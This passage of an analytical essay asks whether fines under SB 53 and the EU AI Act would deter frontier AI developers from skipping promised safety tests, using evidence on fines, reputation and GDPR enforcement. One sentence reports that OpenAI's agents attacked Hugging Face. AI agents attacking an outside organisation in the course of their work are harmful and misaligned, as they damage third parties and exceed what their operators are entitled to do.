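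### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also make conduct worse. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a 1998 experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to wait. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing.

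Late collections at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 while the fine was in force. The centres abolished the fine after twelve weeks, but late collections did not fall. They averaged nearly 19 a week over the last four weeks, while the number at the other centres had gradually fallen from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini prefer the explanation that the fine gave parents information. The parents' contract gave the closing time but not the consequence of missing it, so a parent who was often late might have worried about something serious, such as losing the child's place. Parents inferred from the fine that the worst that could happen was a 10-shekel charge, which was cheap compared with a babysitter at 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Abolishing the fine did not restore their uncertainty.

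Developers could interpret a $1 million cap in a similar way. Before 2026, a company that broke a published safety promise did not know what the consequences would be, but a manager who wants to launch can now tell colleagues that the breach will cost at most $1 million. The comparison is imperfect because parents knew that the centre would always catch them and that the fine was the only consequence. Developers can also face lawsuits under other statutes, as OpenAI has in California.

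The result may also be fragile. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) surveyed people about a version of the situation and found that fines did deter lateness. They saw very little sign that a fine weakened social motives for being on time, and respondents went back to their earlier behaviour once the fine ended. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behaviour. Gneezy and Rustichini never claimed that every fine backfires, and they thought a very large one would probably have stopped the lateness. Their experiment is a reason to be wary of fines that are small compared with what people gain by paying them.

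### How much does a damaged reputation cost?

For some kinds of misconduct, companies lose less from fines than from damage to their reputation. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for financial misreporting between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational loss, meaning the fall in a company's value because investors expected lower sales and higher financing costs, was more than 7.5 times as large.

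The companies lost 38% of their market value on average as news of the misconduct came out. Karpoff and colleagues attributed two-thirds of that loss to reputation, 9% to expected legal penalties and about a quarter to the correction of an inflated share price, which they did not count as a penalty.

The sample contains only companies that were caught. In an average year the authorities acted against 0.32% of listed companies. VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets* cites an estimate that about 15% commit fraud in any year. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but if they did, about one fraudulent company in fifty would face action each year. Misconduct can therefore be common even if the companies that are caught suffer heavy reputational losses.

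Reputation also protects some victims better than others. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied share prices when British regulators announced penalties between 2001 and 2011. They found reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fines, but only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When it had hurt outsiders, the share price did not suffer. Customers have less reason to leave a bank that cheated somebody else than one that cheated them. The researchers conclude in their VoxEU column that fines should be much larger when the victims are outsiders.

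This is a problem for AI safety law, because most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers to the developer. Hugging Face was also an outsider when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A false statement about testing is more likely to damage a developer's reputation, because business customers may have relied on it. After its November 2026 listing, Anthropic also has public shareholders who could feel deceived. OpenAI has no public share price, so its investors' reaction would appear only when it next raised money or someone sold shares privately.

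The closest large case is Facebook, which agreed in July 2019 to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a $5 billion civil penalty for breaking a 2012 order that barred it from misleading users about their privacy. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, three times the percentage in Article 101. The statute capped penalties at only about $42,500 per violation in 2019, so the FTC would have needed some 118,000 violations to reach $5 billion, which was plausible for a service with more than two billion users.

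When newspapers reported the coming settlement on 12 July, Facebook's shares rose by 1.8%, adding about $10 billion to its value, twice the penalty. The share price already reflected most of the penalty, because Facebook had told investors in April that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion. Some investors had probably also feared stricter limits on how the company could use data, and were relieved to avoid them. The rise is therefore weaker proof than many commentators thought that investors regarded $5 billion as a cost of business. Armour and colleagues chose Britain to avoid this problem, because regulators there announced the misconduct and the penalty together, with no earlier news for investors to react to.

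Facebook had suffered more in March 2018, when its shares fell by about 7% on the first trading day after reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. The shares recovered within two months, which suggests that investors soon stopped expecting users and advertisers to leave.

It is hard to tell whether the penalty changed Facebook's conduct. The settlement also required a privacy committee on the board, an independent assessor and personal certifications by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, so any improvement may have come from these. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order too, which Meta disputed. Facebook resembles a frontier developer in its size, its speed and the kind of promise it broke, but it is only one company, and there is no similar unpunished company to compare it with.

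### Privacy fines in Europe

The GDPR has produced many more cases. CMS (2025), a law firm that tracks GDPR fines, counted 2,245 with complete details by March 2025. Nearly all of the ten largest fines were against big technology and social media companies, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025).

Companies changed how they handled data after the GDPR. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* reports a study that compared EU firms with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the EU firms stored over a quarter less data than expected from that comparison and processed 15% less. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), which surveys earlier research, notes that websites embedded fewer trackers, but the tracking industry kept its overall structure and may have become more concentrated.

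These effects can't be attributed to fines alone, because companies were also reacting to the GDPR's new duties, guidance from regulators and customers' questions. CNIL (2025), the French privacy regulator, explains that a sound study needs a comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Good comparison groups are scarce, since the GDPR applied across the EU from the same day and websites aimed at countries outside the EU changed as well.

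CNIL's €50 million fine on Google in January 2019 shows how hard it is to measure a fine's effect. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that website visits fell most in the months around the fine, but could not separate the fine's effect from a decline already under way. Visits are also a poor measure of whether companies obeyed the law.

Cookie banners, the pop-up notices that ask visitors to accept tracking, allow a more direct test because outsiders can see whether they comply. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) compared countries over time and found that guidance and enforcement by national regulators were pivotal in getting websites to comply. Most improvements came from website owners rather than the firms that supply banners. The study treats guidance and enforcement together, and the two may well depend on each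 other, since website owners need to understand a rule to obey it and may ignore it if nobody enforces it. Outsiders can also see when an AI developer has not published a transparency report, but not when it has skipped an internal test.

Slow collection weakens European fines. Ireland's regulator had fined large technology companies more than €4 billion but collected only €20 million, or 0.5%, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?*, which cites the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, paying a fine after five years of appeals costs it about 38% less than paying today, unless interest is added. In competition cases, the European Commission makes companies pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee while they appeal. If it does the same under the AI Act, developers will gain less from delay.

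Large potential fines may also lead investors to punish companies more for failures. Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity* describes research finding that data breaches became less likely after the GDPR, equivalent to ten fewer a year. When a breach occurred, shares of companies under the stricter rules fell by up to 5.3% more than those of other companies. The researchers think investors were anticipating fines and legal costs. Under a $1 million cap, investors in OpenAI or Anthropic would have no comparable fines to anticipate.

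### Delaying a launch to keep a promise

Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year. It has promised in its framework that outside experts will test every model before release, and the experts need another month with the newest one. The model would add 5% to revenue, so waiting a month would reduce sales by $83 million. The gain from launching on time is smaller, say $40 million, because some customers would buy later anyway and serving customers costs money.

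Under the theory set out at the start, the developer breaks its promise if $40 million is more than the penalty multiplied by the probability of paying it. At $1 million per violation, the attorney general would need more than 40 violations to deter the developer, even if a penalty were certain. The table shows the break-even points at lower probabilities, assuming the court imposes the maximum for every violation. The maximum EU fine for this developer is 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million.

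| Probability of a penalty | Violations needed at $1 million each | EU fine needed | Share of the $600 million ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41 | $40 million | 7% |
| 50% | 81 | $80 million | 13% |
| 20% | 201 | $200 million | 33% |
| 10% | 401 | $400 million | 67% |
| 5% | 801 | $800 million | Above the ceiling |

Launching without the promised test would probably count as a handful of violations under SB 53. With five violations and a one-in-five chance of a penalty, the developer's expected penalty is $1 million, compared with a gain of $40 million. If a court counted each day without the test as a separate violation, it would take more than six months to reach 201 violations, the point at which the expected penalty exceeds the gain. New York's higher cap for later violations lowers that number to 68, still far more than one skipped test is likely to produce.

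A single EU fine at the maximum would deter this developer if the chance of being fined were above one in fifteen. But the Commission's fines in its recent platform cases have been well below the maximum. A fine of a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million, would deter the developer only if the chance were above two in three, and a fine of a twentieth would not deter it even if the fine were certain.

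The $40 million is an assumption and could easily be wrong. If the model added only 1% to revenue, the gain would be $8 million, and the attorney general would still need 41 violations at a one-in-five chance. If a rival launched that month and kept the customers for good, the gain could be several times larger.

Company size affects the results under the two laws differently. A developer with revenue of $1 billion and the same ratio of gain to revenue would gain $2 million by launching on time. With a one-in-five chance of being fined, the expected penalties under the state law would exceed that gain at 11 violations, compared with 201 for the larger company. The EU ceiling would be $30 million, and the break-even probability would stay at one in fifteen. The best argument for a percentage ceiling in this kind of case is that it keeps pace with gains that grow with revenue.

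### Publishing a document

The same method gives a very different result when compliance is cheap. Suppose, as before, that a transparency report costs $100,000 to write and reveals nothing embarrassing. The risk of a single $1 million penalty outweighs the saving from not writing the report if the probability of the penalty is above 10%. A missing report is easy to spot, so the main uncertainty is whether the attorney general would sue.

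The court might also consider a late report a minor violation and order only $200,000. The probability of a penalty would then have to exceed one half to deter a developer that saves $100,000 by reporting late. Even so, the developer would be taking a legal risk to save what OpenAI takes in about every minute at its September run rate. Under the 3% ceiling, a maximum fine of $600 million would deter the developer if the probability were just over one in 6,000, though no regulator would impose that much for a late report.

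SB 53's cap therefore seems about right for routine paperwork and far too low for a launch.

### Could small penalties be enough?

The argument that $1 million is enough depends on the other consequences of a court finding that a company has broken a safety law, since a frontier developer might not miss the money. Customers may leave, investors may demand changes, employees may resign, and legislators may write a stricter law. A court finding could hurt a company far more than a watchdog's accusation, which the company can dispute.

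A small loss of reputation could plausibly deter a developer when a $1 million penalty would not. If investors valued the developer with $20 billion in revenue at 18 times its revenue, as they did Anthropic at its listing, it would be worth $360 billion. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, a $200 million loss would be enough to offset the $40 million gain from an early launch. That loss is less than 0.06% of the company's value, a smaller change than most listed companies see on an ordinary day.

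The British evidence is the main reason for doubt, since it suggests that a company's reputation may hardly suffer when the victims are outsiders. Investors might also care more about the early launch than about the breach. If they took the launch as a sign that the company was ahead of its rivals, its value could rise by far more than $40 million. Business customers may be more concerned about the breach. A bank or hospital that builds a developer's model into its own systems must answer to its own regulators, and could reasonably ask why the developer skipped a test it had promised.

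Whistleblowers also help, by making a penalty more likely rather than larger. Evidence from paper mills suggests that companies respond strongly when they come to expect enforcement. But in the launch example, even if a penalty were certain, five violations would cost $5 million against a gain of $40 million. Employees' reports would deter such a launch only if they led to other consequences, such as a lawsuit under a broader statute or an order to stop selling the model.

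A proven, deliberate breach of SB 53 would be a strong argument for raising the law's penalty cap, and the threat of stricter law gives developers a reason to comply. That threat is weakened because a stricter law would burden every developer, while only one would gain from launching early. A company in a close race might accept a small share of that future burden in return for an immediate lead.

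If these other pressures fail, the fine is the only deterrent left, and the day-care centres look like the right comparison. A developer could set aside a few million dollars for each launch and treat its framework as optional. Developers could also learn from one another to worry less about violations. Shimshack and Ward expect a mill to lower its estimate of the risk when it sees regulators leave violations unpunished. Similarly, if the first developer to pay $1 million lost no customers and raised its next round of funding without trouble, its rivals would learn that they had little to fear beyond the penalty itself.

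### The risks of very large fines

A higher cap would allow fines large enough to matter to developers, but it could also lead companies to hide more breaches. Suppose a developer discovers that a team skipped a promised safeguard. If it tells the authorities, it will pay the fine. If it keeps quiet, there is a one-in-five chance that they find out and fine it double. Hiding the breach therefore saves 60% of the fine on average. That is $600,000 on a $1 million fine, which is hardly worth a cover-up involving several employees, but $360 million on a $600 million fine.

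Regulators can reduce this danger by giving a discount to companies that report themselves. Shimshack and Ward cite a 1994 paper by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showing that this need not weaken deterrence if a company that reports pays about what it would have expected to pay by staying silent, which in the example is 40% of the fine. The employees who wrote the mills' reports also faced the threat of prison for falsifying records, which helped keep the mills honest. SB 53 penalizes the company for a false statement, so the employees who write its reports may worry less.

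Large penalties could also make honest companies more guarded. If an awkward sentence in a safety report might cost 3% of turnover, lawyers will want to remove it, and engineers may stop putting their doubts in writing. The company might also promise less in its framework. This is a serious objection to large penalties for disclosure failures under a law like SB 53, whose supporters mainly want information. It is a weaker objection to a large penalty for knowingly skipping a safeguard, because there is no useful candour to protect.

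Opponents of large fines also worry about smaller companies, and some evidence from the GDPR supports them. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, cites a study in which websites used fewer outside technology suppliers after the law took effect, while concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook were among the main beneficiaries. The review also describes interviews in which practitioners thought compliance manageable for large organisations but feared that smaller ones lacked the resources. Survey figures quoted by ITPro put typical compliance costs at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones.

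These are mostly costs of complying with the duties, which companies bear whether or not they are fined. A higher maximum fine adds to these costs only if it makes small companies buy more legal advice or stay out of the market. SB 53's revenue threshold avoids this, and even without a threshold, a cap set purely as a percentage of revenue would stay low for a small company. The objection is strongest against the EU's alternative ceiling of €15 million, which lets the Commission fine a start-up far more than 3% of its turnover.
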